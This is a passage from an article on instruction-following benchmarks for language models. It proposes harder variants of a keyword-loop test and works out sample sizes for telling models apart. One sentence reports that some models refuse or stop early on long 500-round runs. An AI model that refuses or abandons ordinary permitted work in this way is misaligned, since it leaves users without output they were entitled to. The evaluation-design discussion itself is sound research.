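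Most of the drop at three levels could therefore come from having more rules to get right, the same compounding that affects long keyword runs. Nesting itself seems to add some difficulty, since tripling the number of rules at one level would lower GPT-5.5's score to about 65%, but it scored 49% at three levels. Unlike the two older benchmarks, this one still separates fairly recent models, though stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested.

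### A version that could still separate models

The keyword loop could become useful again with a few changes, each of which makes a different part of the task harder:

| Change | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | 500 rounds | whether the model stays reliable |
| Fixed selection rule | the next keyword is the third noun | applying a rule instead of choosing freely |
| Delayed keyword | use the word chosen three rounds ago | finding the right word among old ones |
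| No repeats | never choose the same keyword twice | comparing a choice with the whole history |
| Replacement | the user changes the keyword midway | acting on new information |

A tester should first try each change on its own. If a model fails with all five in force, the tester can't tell from that result which change caused the failure.

A run of 500 rounds would total about 7,000 words if its sentences were as long as those in the "art" run. Some models refuse or stop early at that length, so the tester should report early stops separately from broken rules. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) describes the IFScale benchmark, which sets 500 keyword instructions for a business report. Those keywords are all given at the start and all belong in one text, whereas a long keyword loop requires only one keyword at a time.

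Because the selection rule is fixed, the model can't pick a convenient word. Mao and Chen's results suggest that this could make even short runs difficult. When a rule fixed the first word of a particular paragraph, GPT-5.5 complied 97.8% of the time and Kimi K2.5 complied 40.4% of the time. Choosing the third noun is a different task, but a model that did it correctly in 97.8% of rounds would complete only 57% of 25-round runs without an error.

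"The third noun" can be hard to score because a compound may count as one noun or two. In "Wood carving is a popular form", "form" is the third noun if "wood" and "carving" count separately, but the second if "wood carving" counts as one. A rule such as "the last word with at least six letters" would avoid this ambiguity, and a simple program could check it. The prompt would also have to require every sentence to contain such a word.

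With a delay of three rounds, the fifth sentence of the "art" run would need to contain "sculpture", chosen in round 2, not "wood", chosen in round 4. The prompt would have to supply a starting word for each of the first three rounds. This change stops a model from succeeding just by copying the keyword on the line above. A model that handled the original version without trouble but scored much lower on this one would probably have trouble picking out the right keyword from several in the text.

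The ban on repeats makes little difference in short runs. If a model picked words at random from a pool of 5,000, it would have about a 0.5% chance of repeating a word in round 25, compared with 10% in round 500. Because the rule becomes harder to follow as the run goes on, a tester who wants to know whether longer text alone makes a model less reliable should leave it out.

A replacement keyword would normally arrive in a new message, which could itself cause errors. *AdvancedIF* (2025) found that models followed instructions less well over several turns than in a single turn. The tester should therefore interrupt some runs with a message that leaves the keyword unchanged. If the model does worse only when the keyword changes, the interruption isn't the cause.

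### How many runs would this take?

The two models with accuracies of 0.998 and 0.9998 per round would complete about 37% and 90% of 500-round runs without an error. The table shows how many independent runs of each length a tester would need from each model to detect the difference. It assumes a constant error rate, 5% significance and 80% power, with a standard correction for small samples.

| Rounds per run | Error-free at 0.998 | Error-free at 0.9998 | Runs per model | Total rounds per model |
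|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 257 | 6,425 |
| 100 | 81.9% | 98.0% | 65 | 6,500 |
| 250 | 60.6% | 95.1% | 27 | 6,750 |
| 500 | 36.8% | 90.5% | 15 | 7,500 |

Longer runs greatly reduce the number of runs needed but don't reduce the total amount of text. At all four lengths, each model has to write between 6,000 and 8,000 rounds, because rare errors take many rounds to detect. The original test had only 1,500. Counting every error, rather than just whether a run failed, would lower the total to about 5,500 rounds if errors were independent.

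Long runs still have two advantages. Fifteen long runs need only 15 different starting words, whereas 257 independent short runs would need 257. Long runs can also show whether accuracy declines over the course of a run. In 7,500 rounds, a model with an accuracy of 0.998 would make about 15 errors. If at least 12 of those fell in the second half of the runs, that would be reasonable evidence of a decline, although earlier errors might have caused some of the later ones. A model with an accuracy of 0.9998 would make one or two errors, too few to show any trend.
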